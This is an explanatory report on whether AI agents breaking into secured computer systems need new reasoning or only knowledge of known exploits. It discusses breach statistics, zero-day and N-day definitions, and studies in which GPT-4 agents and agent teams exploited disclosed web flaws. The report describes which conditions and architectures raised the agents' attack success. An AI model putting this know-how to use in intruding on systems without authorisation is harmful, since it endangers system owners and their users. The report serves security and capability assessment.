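# Does breaking into secured computer systems take new reasoning, or only knowledge of known exploits?

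## What counts as known exploit knowledge, and what counts as new reasoning?

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous collection of text and code to produce its own. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also run these models as agents, which can type commands, read the results and choose what to try next. An agent can look for a way into other people's computers, and people disagree about how much originality that takes. Some argue that a model that cannot go beyond what it learned in training poses little danger to a secured system, meaning one whose owner restricts access to it, because the defenders know the same flaws and have fixed them. Others argue that owners often leave known flaws open, and that much of what looks like originality in an attack is the patient application of old ideas to a new target. Whether the two sides disagree depends on what they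 mean by "known".

### How an intrusion proceeds

An intrusion, as the term is used here, is gaining access to a computer system, or rights on it, that the owner has not granted. The intruder can be a stranger or an employee who turns an ordinary account into an administrator's account. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *intrusion* more broadly, to cover anyone who "gains, or attempts to gain, access" to a system without authorisation. The narrower sense is more useful for the question of who gets in.

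MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains public security catalogues, sorts what intruders do into 15 "tactics", each named for a goal. The intruder first learns about the target (reconnaissance), then gains a foothold in the network (initial access). The foothold often carries few permissions, so the intruder tries to gain more (privilege escalation). The intruder also maps the network (discovery), steals passwords, and moves to other machines (lateral movement). Most of the remaining tactics concern staying in, hiding, disabling defences, and achieving the intruder's final aim, such as copying data out or destroying it.

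Reconnaissance and discovery consist entirely of learning about one particular target, such as the layout of a company's network, which no textbook describes. Even a routine intrusion therefore takes some knowledge that the intruder lacked at the start. If "new reasoning" meant learning anything new, every intrusion would need it and the question would be trivial. Whether an intrusion takes new reasoning depends instead on what kind of thing the intruder has to work out and how hard that is.

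### Flaws, and what people know about them

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in a program, or in the way someone set it up, that lets people do what the security rules forbid. NIST's glossary entry for *vulnerability* lists more than a dozen definitions, several of which also include weaknesses in an organisation's procedures. Under those, a help desk that gives new passwords to anyone who phones would count. The narrower definition is convenient here because it separates errors in computers from people's failings, and a software update can fix only the former.

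*ExploitGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on 898 cases drawn from real flaws, describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack". A proof of concept is an input that shows someone can trigger the flaw, often by crashing the program, but gives an attacker nothing useful. An exploit is a program or sequence of inputs that uses the flaw to gain access or rights. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) graded the two differently when it tested Anthropic's models on flaws in the Firefox browser. For a proof of concept, the model's file had to crash the unrepaired version of the browser's JavaScript engine and leave the repaired version running. For an exploit, it had to read a secret from a file that the engine's restrictions blocked access to.

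Once a flaw becomes public, it usually gets a numbered entry in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, with a short description that often does not explain how to exploit it. *CVE-Bench* (2025), which tested agents on flaws in web applications, calls such descriptions "often brief and high-level". *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) notes that many disclosures give no steps, so an attacker has to recreate them. A flaw can therefore be "known", in the sense of having a CVE number, while the public record contains very little about how to exploit it.

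A zero-day, as Xiao and colleagues use the term, is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, but usage varies enough to mislead. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, defines a zero-day as a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public. Under this definition, a flaw that the maintainers know about and are still fixing can be a zero-day, and one that a researcher finds and reports privately may never become one.

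Benchmarks use "zero-day" even more loosely. *CVE-Bench* has a "zero-day setting" in which the flaws are already public but the agent isn't given their descriptions. *BountyBench* (2025) draws on reports that bug hunters had already published, so "detecting a zero day" there presumably means finding the flaw without its report. An agent that succeeds on either test may have found the flaw on its own, or the flaw may have been in its training data.

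An N-day, or one-day, is a disclosed flaw, usually with a patch available, that remains on machines where the patch isn't installed. The 2024 paper on one-day flaws places disclosure at *t* = 1 and the patch's arrival on the system at *t* = *n*. Between those times, the attacker has a description of the flaw and the system is still vulnerable. The patch gap is the part of that interval between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given system. The fix can also help attackers find the flaw, since anyone can compare the old version of the program with the new one and see what changed.

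Even careful vendors usually have a patch gap. In the Firefox fixes they studied, Xiao and colleagues found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public source code and its release to users, which they consider fast for the industry. For Windows, they use Microsoft's Autopatch service as a reference. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and it forces a reboot only on day 11. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix.

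### Ways in that need no software flaw

Intruders can also get in when the software has no errors, using several of the eleven main routes to first access that MITRE lists. In phishing, they deceive someone into handing over a password or opening a file, by email, messaging service or telephone. An intruder with a stolen password logs in as its owner would. Some devices still have their factory-set account and password. Others have a wrong setting that lets intruders in, or give access to a supplier whose own security is poor.

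Patching fixes none of these, though the line between a flaw and a bad setting is not always clear. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) advise that insecure default settings count as vulnerabilities, while well-documented changes that an authorised user makes do not. The catalogue should therefore list an insecure default, but it probably won't list an insecure setting that an administrator chose. A system can have every available update and still be easy to enter.

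### Where a model's knowledge comes from

When a model breaks into a system through a flaw, its knowledge of the flaw may be stored, supplied or inferred. Stored knowledge is what the model can reproduce from its training without being told it or looking it up. It ends at the model's knowledge cut-off, the date after which nothing entered the training data. Supplied knowledge is what the model receives or retrieves while it works, such as an advisory, a patch or the program's source code. Inferred knowledge is what the model works out about the target by reasoning and testing, beyond what was stored or supplied.

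In an invented example, the login page for a small-town library's online catalogue asks members for a password and then for a code from their phone. The programmer forgot to make the program check that a member has completed the second step before it opens the account.

If a researcher published this flaw two years ago, the write-up was in the model's training data, and the library never updated its software, the model can use stored knowledge and only has to recognise the product and recall the flaw. If the write-up appeared last week, after the training cut-off, the knowledge has to be supplied, either by someone giving the model the write-up or by letting it search online. If the vendor published only a patch that adds one line to the program, with no explanation, the model must also use a little inference to work out from that line what was missing. If nobody has noticed the missing check,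 the model has to discover it by reading the code or by testing a copy of the page and seeing that the second step makes no difference.

Even in this last case, the model draws on its training. Many programmers have failed to enforce a required step, and people have written about that mistake, which is why the model looks for it. Any inference about software, by a model or a human expert, probably relies on some stored knowledge, so the practical task is to identify which parts of a success came from that knowledge and which came from new reasoning.

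Researchers try to separate known exploit knowledge from new reasoning by controlling what information the model gets. For the Windows half of their study, Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws from January and February 2026, after the knowledge cut-offs of all the models they tested. The models received the program files from before and after each repair, a comparison of the two, Microsoft's short public advisory and some standard aids for reading compiled programs. They had no network access, so any information they had about those flaws was either supplied or inferred. They could still have used stored knowledge of Windows in general and of past attacks on it. In the Firefox half, the models saw the repair itself, but the researchers removed the test Mozilla had written for it and withheld the advisory and the original finder's demonstration, which left more to infer.

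*CVE-Bench* tested agents with and without the public description of each flaw. The agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the description and up to 25% with it. Those rates date from March 2025 and don't show how current models would perform, but the comparison is still useful because the main difference between the two conditions was a short piece of text. One agent, AutoGPT, did better without the description because it sometimes found easier flaws than the ones described.

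Stored knowledge is the hardest of the three to rule out. If a test's answers are in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may succeed by recalling them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say this is a large part of why Anthropic turned from testing on known flaws to testing on zero-days. They argue that if a flaw was previously unknown, the model's discovery of it "must be genuine". That seems right for the individual flaw, unless someone had described it somewhere the maintainers never read, but the idea behind the discovery may not have been new to the model.

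### Known to the world, or known to the model?

A flaw disclosed last week is public, but it isn't in the training data of any model whose data ended before then. A model may also be unable to reproduce a disclosure that was in its training data. Conversely, a flaw that a model has just found may be unknown to people until somebody reports it.

Margaret Boden's distinction between two kinds of new idea applies here. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) calls an idea psychologically new, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who had it, even if others had it earlier. An idea is historically new, or H-creative, if it is P-creative and no one has had it before. Her essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), from the National Humanities Center, adds "so far as we know" to the historical definition. That qualification matters in computer security because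 spies and criminals have strong reasons to keep their discoveries secret, so a flaw that is new to the public record may have been known to someone for years.

Boden thought that psychological novelty was the thing to explain, because historical novelty is only a special case of it. Psychological novelty is also the right measure of what a model can do. A model that works out the library's missing check unaided has shown the ability, even if a researcher elsewhere published the flaw a month ago. Whether a careful owner could have been ready depends on something close to historical novelty, because the owner relies on the vendor for a patch, and the vendor can patch only the flaws it knows about.

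The distinction between known exploits and new reasoning is harder to apply to models than to people. It is usually clear enough whether an idea was new to a person. A model may have learned too little from a vulnerability disclosure to recite it but still guess better because of it, and to an observer this looks much like new reasoning.

### A new flaw, a new technique, a new class

Novelty is also a matter of degree. Besides CVE, MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of error behind individual flaws. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on CWE distinguishes a weakness, an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, from a vulnerability, a specific instance in a specific product. One weakness in CWE can be the root cause of many vulnerabilities in CVE. A third list, CAPEC, describes common methods attackers use to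 exploit weaknesses.

The smallest novelty is thus a new instance of a known class of flaw. The library's missing check is an example if nobody had noticed it before, because forgotten checks have long been a known type of flaw.

A new exploitation technique is broader. It is a general method for turning a type of flaw into access, and an attacker can reuse it on many flaws. Suppose programmers had known for years about skipped steps like the library's but ignored them, because an account opened that way shows only an empty page. Then someone works out a general method for getting from the empty page to a working account, at the library and at any other site with the same fault. The flaw and its class are both old, but site owners no longer have that reason to ignore them.

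The largest step in new reasoning is finding a new class of flaw. A login page can perform every check correctly and still leak information through a channel nobody had considered part of its security, such as the time it takes to respond. The first person to notice this had found a new type of error, but it is now well known and has its own entries in the catalogue.

In attacks by humans, the type of flaw can be familiar while the technique used to exploit it is new. Google's review covers 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public, and Charrier and colleagues describe many of the underlying errors as "known, yet prolific, problems". Mistakes in handling memory, a long-familiar class, account for roughly 35% of the flaws. But they also report that attackers, particularly companies that sell spyware to governments and other clients, found new ways past recently added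 protections. Even specialists who have the exploit can hesitate to call a class new. Charrier and colleagues write that the class and route of attack for one Android flaw "may be new publicly", but add that Google had seen attackers use the same route before, with related flaws that were already public.

Boden's account of how new ideas arise in art and science helps to explain the hesitation. Exploration means moving around within an accepted style of thought and finding places nobody had visited, much like finding another instance of a known class of flaw. Transformation changes the rules of the style itself, and discovering a new class resembles that. Her example is the chemist Kekulé, who proposed that benzene is a ring when chemists took such molecules to be strings. She concedes that no clear line separates exploring from transforming, since even a small change of rule permits something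 that was impossible before. CWE has the same difficulty because it arranges weaknesses by abstraction, from very general "pillars" down to "variants" tied to one language or technology, so a discovery can be a new variant under an old pillar. A new class can also appear without anyone discovering an error. The CVE Program's rules allow for new types of vulnerability that arise because the world has changed, as when faster computers make a once-sound encryption method unsafe.

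Boden's remaining kind of creativity is combination, which means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. An intruder does this by linking several ordinary flaws in an order nobody has tried, and the result can be new in history even if every flaw was already known. In 2009 Boden judged combination the hardest kind for computers because they lacked the store of world knowledge people use to tell an apt combination from a pointless one. Language models now have a very large store of such knowledge, so if they lack some kind of creativity, it is probably not combination.

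### Three kinds of target

How much new reasoning an intruder needs depends on the target. A neglected system has flaws that its owner could have fixed months or years ago, or still has its factory password. An ordinarily patched system gets updates days or weeks after their release. A fully patched and hardened system has every available fix, plus protections that make the remaining flaws harder to exploit.

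Systems can go unpatched for reasons other than carelessness. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances, which may have fixed maintenance windows, firmware that only the vendor can change, or guarantees that they will never go offline. A model trained last year can have learned about a three-year-old flaw that such a system still has. Stored knowledge may therefore be enough to supply the flaw, but the model must still identify the system it is attacking.

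An ordinarily patched system is harder to break into for a model that relies on memory. Models are usually released months after their knowledge cut-off. By then, a system that closes disclosed flaws within weeks has closed most of those that could have appeared in the model's training data. The disclosed flaws still open are the most recent, and the model can use information about them only if someone supplies the advisory or patch, or if it can look them up. Against ordinarily patched systems, which a great many organisations must have, a model's access to recent information may matter more than its originality.

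Disclosed flaws with available fixes don't help an intruder break into a fully patched and hardened system. The intruder needs a zero-day, or a way in that uses no software flaw, such as a stolen password. The zero-day can belong to a familiar class of flaws, as long as nobody has reported that particular flaw. An intruder may also need a new technique, because some protections, as Xiao and colleagues note, "retire whole exploit classes at once". *ExploitGym* varies the protections around each flaw to measure how much difference they make.

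Carlini and colleagues report that a model took control of "fully patched targets", but those targets are open-source programs in a benchmark. An organisation's network has more layers, and sometimes people watching it. It also has employees with passwords. Whether a model barred from extending its knowledge could get into such a network also depends on what the bar forbids, because a ban on looking things up restricts it much less than a ban on working things out.

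## How often do intruders need a flaw that nobody knew about?

Security companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly counts of how the intruders, who until recently were nearly always people, got in. These counts suggest that most intruders didn't need a zero-day, so most systems may not be safe from a model that can't find one. But the counts differ in what they measure, and their headline figures don't show how many intrusions began with a zero-day.

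### How intruders first get in

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual Data Breach Investigations Report based on its own cases and those of other investigators and police forces. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. According to Security Point Break (2026), intruders first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of cases, up from 20% a year earlier, and by abusing credentials such as stolen passwords in 13%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the report's 19-year history that credentials did not rank first. Their share fell partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an intruder wins someone's trust with an invented story.

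Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for clients, covers its 2025 work in *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The report's figures below are shares of the cases in which investigators could tell how the intruder first got in.

| First way in | Share | What Mandiant counts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | Use of a software flaw that has a CVE number |
| Voice phishing | 11% | Deceiving someone in live conversation |
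| Prior compromise | 10% | Using a foothold that a different group had made |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | Logging in with leaked, bought or harvested passwords |
| Web compromise | 8% | Malicious advertisements, hacked sites, rigged search results |
| Email phishing | 6% | Deceiving someone by email |
| Insider | 6% | Staff or contractors misusing their access |
| Third-party compromise | 5% | Coming in through another organisation's accounts or systems |
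| Other | 13% | Password guessing, tampering with software before delivery, and more |

Together, the two kinds of phishing, stolen credentials and insiders account for 32%, the same share as exploits. Most of the insiders were North Korean IT workers who got their jobs using false or stolen identities, so that category is largely deception too. None of these routes requires a software flaw.

Exploits are much less common in cloud intrusions. SecurityWeek reports that they accounted for only 6% of the cloud intrusions Mandiant investigated, compared with 23% for voice phishing and 16% for stolen credentials. A likely reason is that cloud providers patch most of the software, which makes customers' accounts the easier way in.

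Mandiant's 32% includes both zero-days and N-days, because a zero-day normally gets a CVE number once it becomes known. Even if every one of those exploits had used a zero-day, about two thirds of the intruders would have got in some other way. This upper limit is rough, because a "prior compromise" may have begun with another group's zero-day, and a hacked website may use one against its visitors' browsers. The sample is also biased, because it leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, and the spies who are best at staying hidden are probably also the most likely to have zero-days.

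First access is also only one stage of an intrusion. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may still need a flaw to become an administrator, and one who enters through a flaw may go on to steal passwords. Mike Greene, who runs the credential-security company Enzoic, stresses the second case in comments published in SecurityInfoWatch's *Vulnerability Exploitation Surpasses Stolen Credentials as Top Breach Entry Point*. He has a product to sell, but he is right that a ranking of first steps understates how much intruders rely on passwords.

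### How many of the exploited flaws were zero-days

Zero-days look far more important if we count flaws instead of break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 to 10,740 over the first eight months of 2026. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the year's disclosed flaws, but that was 141 flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11.

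Google's totals and averages allow a rough division into zero-days and N-days:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days (rounded by Google) | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the remainder) | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Zero-days as a share of all | about 76% | about 62% |

Zero-days were thus a clear majority of the distinct flaws in both years, while N-days accounted for about four of the seven extra flaws a month. The N-day share of the growth is uncertain, because Google's earlier review of 2025 counted 90 zero-days, or 7.5 a month instead of 8. With the lower figure, zero-days and N-days contributed equally to the growth. With either figure, N-days more than doubled, while zero-days rose by less than half.

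Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports 22 zero-days in August 2026 alone. If the eight-month average is 11, the other seven months averaged between 9 and 10, hardly more than in 2025. One high month may be chance, but a few more like it would undermine Google's view that attackers are turning recently disclosed flaws into weapons faster and that there is no "flood of new zero-days". Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have language models analyse patches and published proofs of concept than to look for new flaws.

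### What the Google figures leave out

The 141 flaws are apparently those that both became public and were exploited in 2026. *Google* (Greig, 2026), a report for the news site The Record, describes them as "disclosed and exploited" during the eight months. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since 141 times 431 is roughly 61,000, about the total expected from monthly disclosures that climbed from 5,000 to nearly 11,000.

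On that reading, the count leaves out a flaw from 2021 that criminals used every day in 2026. Every flaw missing for this reason is an N-day. The count also favours zero-days because attackers have, by definition, used a zero-day before its patch appears, while a flaw disclosed in late August had only days to become an exploited N-day before the study closed. Attackers will presumably go on to exploit some of the flaws that Google recorded as unexploited, and those will then be N-days too. The zero-day share of all the flaws that attackers were using in 2026 must therefore be lower than 62%, possibly much lower.

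The term "zero-day" here also includes some flaws that the maintainers already knew about. Greig defines it as a flaw exploited before the vendor knows of it, but Google's review of 2025 used the looser test of exploitation before a public patch. *Multiple Chinese hacking groups seen using identical Chrome zero-day exploit* (Martin, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which attackers targeted American defence contractors, NGOs and South-East Asian government agencies through a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built, had already fixed the flaw there, so anyone reading Chromium's public code could have learned of it. Chrome users were still exposed because they had no update to install, but the attackers may have needed less new reasoning if the fix showed them where to look.

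### Why a count of flaws is not a count of intrusions

Google's total counts each flaw once, whether attackers used it on one phone or on ten thousand servers. Suppose that in a year intruders use seven zero-days, each against five carefully chosen people, and three old flaws, each against a thousand neglected servers. Zero-days would then make up 70% of the flaws but only about 1% of the 3,035 intrusions.

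Some commentators confuse the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days with the share of attacks that used zero-days. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve*, a blog post from a security vendor, cites earlier Mandiant figures that zero-days made up 62% of exploited flaws in 2021–22 and 70% in 2023. It concludes that most "real-world exploitation" hits flaws that no owner could have patched in time. That would follow only if attackers used every flaw about equally often.

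Mandiant now estimates the average time from disclosure to first exploitation at minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026). A negative number means that the first attack came before the patch. This figure needs the same care, because it is also an average over flaws and dates only the first attack on each. If a spy agency used a flaw once in March, and criminals used it on thousands of companies after it was patched in April, that flaw would pull the average down even though nearly all its victims could have protected themselves by installing the patch.

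The invented example could also be reversed, since one zero-day can have many victims. The three flaws that Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days when first exploited, or probably were. They were in SAP NetWeaver, Oracle E-Business Suite and Microsoft SharePoint, which are business software that companies expose to the internet. In the Oracle case, a criminal group broke in during August 2025, stole documents and sent extortion emails in September. Mandiant says only that this "may constitute" zero-day exploitation. The malware from that campaign was the kind Mandiant saw most often all year, at about 3%. So the share of intrusions that begin with a zero-day is unlikely to be negligible. Mandiant's figures put it below a third, and the published totals don't narrow it much further.

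The other two flaws show that "zero-day" describes a stage in a flaw's life better than it describes the flaw itself. Google saw evidence that at least four groups had used the SAP flaw before it was patched in April 2025, and it tracked six more that used it afterwards. For SharePoint, the numbers were at least two before and three after. A list of exploited flaws would count both as zero-days, even though more groups started using each one after it became public than before. The later groups could break in without discovering anything new, as long as they had an exploit, or enough information to build one, and victims who hadn't installed the patch.

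Even before a patch exists, most intruders who use a zero-day don't need to have found it themselves. At least four espionage groups used the Chrome flaw with an identical set of tools. Mark Kelly of Proofpoint, the company that reported the attacks, told Martin there was "no way that this is parallel development", since even the variable names in the code matched. A government, a contractor or a commercial seller may have supplied the tools. Somebody had to work out the exploit, but most of the groups got it from someone else. A model given the same tools wouldn't need to work it out either.

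### How fast owners patch

N-days are useful to attackers only while owners leave them unfixed. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used and that have a remedy. This catalogue also counts flaws rather than attacks, so an entry shows that someone has exploited the flaw but not how often. Still, it is the nearest thing defenders have to a priority list, which makes it a fair test of how well they keep up with fixes.

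The organisations in Verizon's data had completely fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). OffSeq's *Vulnerability Exploitation Overtakes Credential Theft as Top Breach Vector* puts the median time to a complete fix at 43 days, and Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) puts it at 32 days a year earlier. Tenable's explanation is plausible: the number of flaws from the catalogue that organisations had to patch also rose sharply. However, Tenable supplied some of Verizon's data and sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in bad news. If the median covers only flaws that were eventually fixed, the real delay is longer.

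Attackers can move much faster than that. A flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products, which an AI agent had found for a security company, became public in February 2026. Google saw one group exploiting the flaw within four days and five more within a week. An organisation that patched at the median pace Verizon reported would have been vulnerable to all six groups for more than a month.

Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to this failure to keep up with patching than to attackers' use of AI, though they expect newer models to make the problem worse, according to CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause* (2026). That explanation implies that many of the exploits behind Verizon's 31% were N-days, since faster patching doesn't help against a flaw that has no patch.

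A patching delay of 43 days is usually too short to help a model that relies on memory, because its training data will normally be older than that. The 26% figure for complete fixes is more worrying. A fix is complete only when every affected machine has been dealt with, so an organisation that has patched 990 of its 1,000 servers still has ten that an intruder can get in through. Some of the unpatched flaws will be old enough to appear in a model's training data.

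### Persistence as an alternative to zero-days

The idea that skilled intruders seldom need zero-days is older than language models. Its best-known advocate is Rob Joyce, who in January 2016 led Tailored Access Operations at the US National Security Agency (NSA), one of the most capable hacking units in the world. In a talk that month at the USENIX Enigma security conference, he said that persistence and focus will get an intruder into a large corporate network without zero-days, and that other routes are easier, less risky and often more productive. He was responding to what he described as a common belief that government hackers rely on zero-days.

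Joyce attributed his unit's success to preparation. His people took the time to know a network better than those who had designed and defended it. They learned which devices and programs were actually running on it, not just which ones its managers believed were there, and waited for somebody to make a mistake, such as opening a connection for a supplier over a weekend. In this report's terms, what they learned is inferred knowledge about one target. Getting it takes effort and judgement, but doesn't require discovering a new flaw, let alone a new kind of flaw.

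Joyce's account deserves some caution, because an agency that collects zero-days has reason to play them down in public. He was also speaking about large networks, which nearly always have an overlooked machine or a careless employee. Still, Mandiant's investigators, who see the results from the victims' side, reached much the same view ten years later, writing that the "vast majority of successful intrusions still stem from human and systemic failures".

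Zero-days often stay undisclosed for years, which is a great advantage to those who can get them. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from between 2002 and 2016 for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). On average, 6.9 years passed between the initial discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile each year. Once someone had found a flaw, building a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

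If those numbers still held, an intruder with a modest stockpile could go for years without a new idea. Whoever found the flaws would already have done the original reasoning, and the intruder would only have to choose one that fitted the target. The numbers may well not hold now. All the exploits came from a single private source, which may have selected ones that would last, and they date from before anyone could set thousands of AI agents to reading code. With disclosures doubling in eight months, other people are probably more likely than before to find a secret flaw.

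### Targets that call for a zero-day

Zero-days matter most when the intruder is after a specific, well-maintained target. An intruder willing to rob any company can look for one that hasn't patched, but one who wants a particular person's messages can't switch to an easier target. A recent phone that installs its own updates, for example, has no default password and no help desk to deceive, and its owner may be a journalist or dissident who is wary of strange links.

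The record of who uses zero-days fits this. Google attributed 42 of the zero-days from 2025 to a type of attacker. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) reports that commercial spyware companies were the first to exploit 15 of them, states the first to exploit 12, and financially motivated criminals the first to exploit nine. The spyware companies concentrate on phones and browsers.

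State espionage groups prefer to target equipment at the edge of a network, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year* (2026) reports that just over half of the zero-days attributed to these groups were in such devices. These devices face the internet, give access to the network behind them, and record little of their own activity. A foreign intelligence service may have few other ways into a ministry or arms manufacturer that patches promptly and trains its staff.

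Attackers' use of a zero-day doesn't prove that they needed one. A deceptive phone call would probably have been enough to breach some of the companies that lost documents through the Oracle flaw. The zero-day let the criminals attack many companies, because it worked on careful and careless customers alike until Oracle issued a patch.

A patch can also come too late for organisations that do everything right. Attackers were already exploiting two flaws in NetScaler, a widely used gateway product, when Citrix fixed them in September 2026. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, advised customers to check their systems for intruders before installing the update, because it would not remove anyone who had already got in.

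## When a model exploits a disclosed flaw, is it remembering it?

People who argue that known exploits are enough for an AI intruder often cite an experiment from April 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Richard Fang and three colleagues set an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4 to attack systems with 15 publicly disclosed flaws. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws when it was given a short description of each, and 7% when it wasn't. Today's models are far more capable, so the rates are out of date, but the gap between them still matters. The 87% could mean that GPT-4 had memorised how to attack known flaws, or that it could build an attack from a description of the flaw. A model that can't look anything up would be dangerous in the first case and much less so in the second.

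### What the descriptions supplied

Fang and colleagues took 14 of their 15 flaws from the CVE catalogue and the other from a 2017 academic paper. Most were in web applications. The researchers rebuilt the vulnerable systems in isolation and gave the agent a browser, a command line, web search and, in the main experiment, the CVE description. The agent had five attempts at each flaw. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 at least once, though only 40% of its individual attempts succeeded.

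GPT-4's training data ended on 6 November 2023, and 11 of the flaws became public after that date. The agent exploited nine of those 11 (82%) and all four older ones, but with so few flaws, the difference means little. Fang and colleagues' explanations for the two failures don't involve memory either. One application's pages were too hard for the agent to navigate. The detailed description of the other flaw was in Chinese, which may have confused an agent with English instructions.

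Two of the 11 later flaws have CVE numbers that begin with 2023, although their entries appeared in early 2024. Somebody had probably reported them by the end of 2023, and a fix or a discussion may have been online before the cut-off. Fang and colleagues single out one of the two, a flaw in a Python package for astronomers, to show that GPT-4 can write a working exploit for a flaw missing from its training data. The possible earlier disclosure makes it a weaker example than they suggest. If we leave both flaws out, GPT-4 still exploited eight of the remaining nine.

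Memory of particular flaws therefore can't explain most of the successes. The experiment without descriptions supports this. GPT-4 had the same stored knowledge in both conditions, so the fall from 13 exploited flaws to one must come from the missing descriptions. Write-ups of the four older flaws could have been in the training data, in one case for six years. But without descriptions the agent exploited only one flaw of any age, so for at least three of the older flaws, GPT-4 either had no usable memory or failed to connect its memory with the program it was attacking.

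Without a description, the agent identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of the five. Fang and colleagues report that it correctly identified 55.6% of the flaws disclosed after GPT-4's knowledge cut-off. There were 11 such flaws, and no whole number out of 11 gives that percentage, but five out of nine does. If the figure is five out of nine, all five correct guesses concerned flaws that GPT-4 was unlikely to have read about, and it recognised none of the older ones. The figure may be a mistake, but it doesn't suggest that memory was helping.

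If the agent already suspected the right flaw in five cases, the description must have given it more than the flaw's name. Fang and colleagues' account of the agent's behaviour suggests that it helped the agent choose which attack to pursue. Without the description, the agent listed several types of attack, chose one, and kept trying versions of it instead of switching to another. It spent about the same effort on the wrong attack rather than giving up early, averaging 21 actions without the description and 24 with it.

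A description of a flaw was far from enough on its own. Fang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and eight open models, and none of them exploited any of the flaws. The researchers thought these weaker models were much worse at using tools. Two widely used scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, also found nothing, but that comparison is less informative because the researchers couldn't run them on several of the flaws.

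GPT-4 also had to learn things that no CVE entry contains. In one successful attack on a WordPress site, the agent spent 70 of its 100 steps finding its way around the site. It inferred this knowledge, but doing so was closer to the patient mapping that Rob Joyce described than to discovering a flaw.

So the agent was given most of the knowledge that made the difference in this study. Besides the descriptions, it may have used published exploits, because it could search the web. The result supports the view that an intruder can exploit a disclosed flaw without discovering anything new about security, but it gives little support to the idea that a model can do so from memory.

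### What happens when nobody describes the flaw

In June 2024, some of the same researchers replaced the single agent with a team, to make it easier to choose an attack and switch to another. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), a planning agent explores the website and decides what looks worth attacking, and a manager sends in specialists, most of which focus on one class of web flaw. When a specialist fails, the manager can try a different one, so no agent has to abandon its own line of attack. The researchers tested the team on 14 web flaws, all published after GPT-4's cut-off.

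"Zero-day" in their title means only that the agents didn't get descriptions of the flaws. All 14 flaws had CVE numbers, and the researchers chose only flaws they could exploit themselves. The wording has misled people. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, reports that the teams exploited "previously unknown vulnerabilities", which would be a much bigger achievement. In Boden's terms, a flaw the team found was new to the model, as far as the dates can show, but not to the world.

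The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, and 18% of individual attempts succeeded. A single GPT-4 agent without descriptions of the flaws exploited half as many in five attempts, and a single agent with descriptions exploited up to 1.8 times as many as the team. In the earlier study, descriptions had multiplied the number of successes by 13. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws differ, but better organisation seems to have made up for much of what the descriptions had supplied, without giving the model any facts about the particular flaws.

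However, Zhu and colleagues put the cost of a successful exploit without the descriptions at $24.40, compared with $8.80 in the earlier study, where the agent had them.

The researchers did give each specialist on the team five or six documents about its class of flaw. When they took the documents away, the success rate of individual attempts fell by more than half, although the share of flaws exploited within five attempts fell by only a fifth. These flaws are among the most written-about on the web, and GPT-4 must have been trained on a great deal of similar material, so the drop probably means that a model uses a text in front of it more reliably than one it learned from in training. If so, a model can have the relevant knowledge stored and still fail to apply it, and a ban on consulting even old textbooks would make it somewhat less successful.

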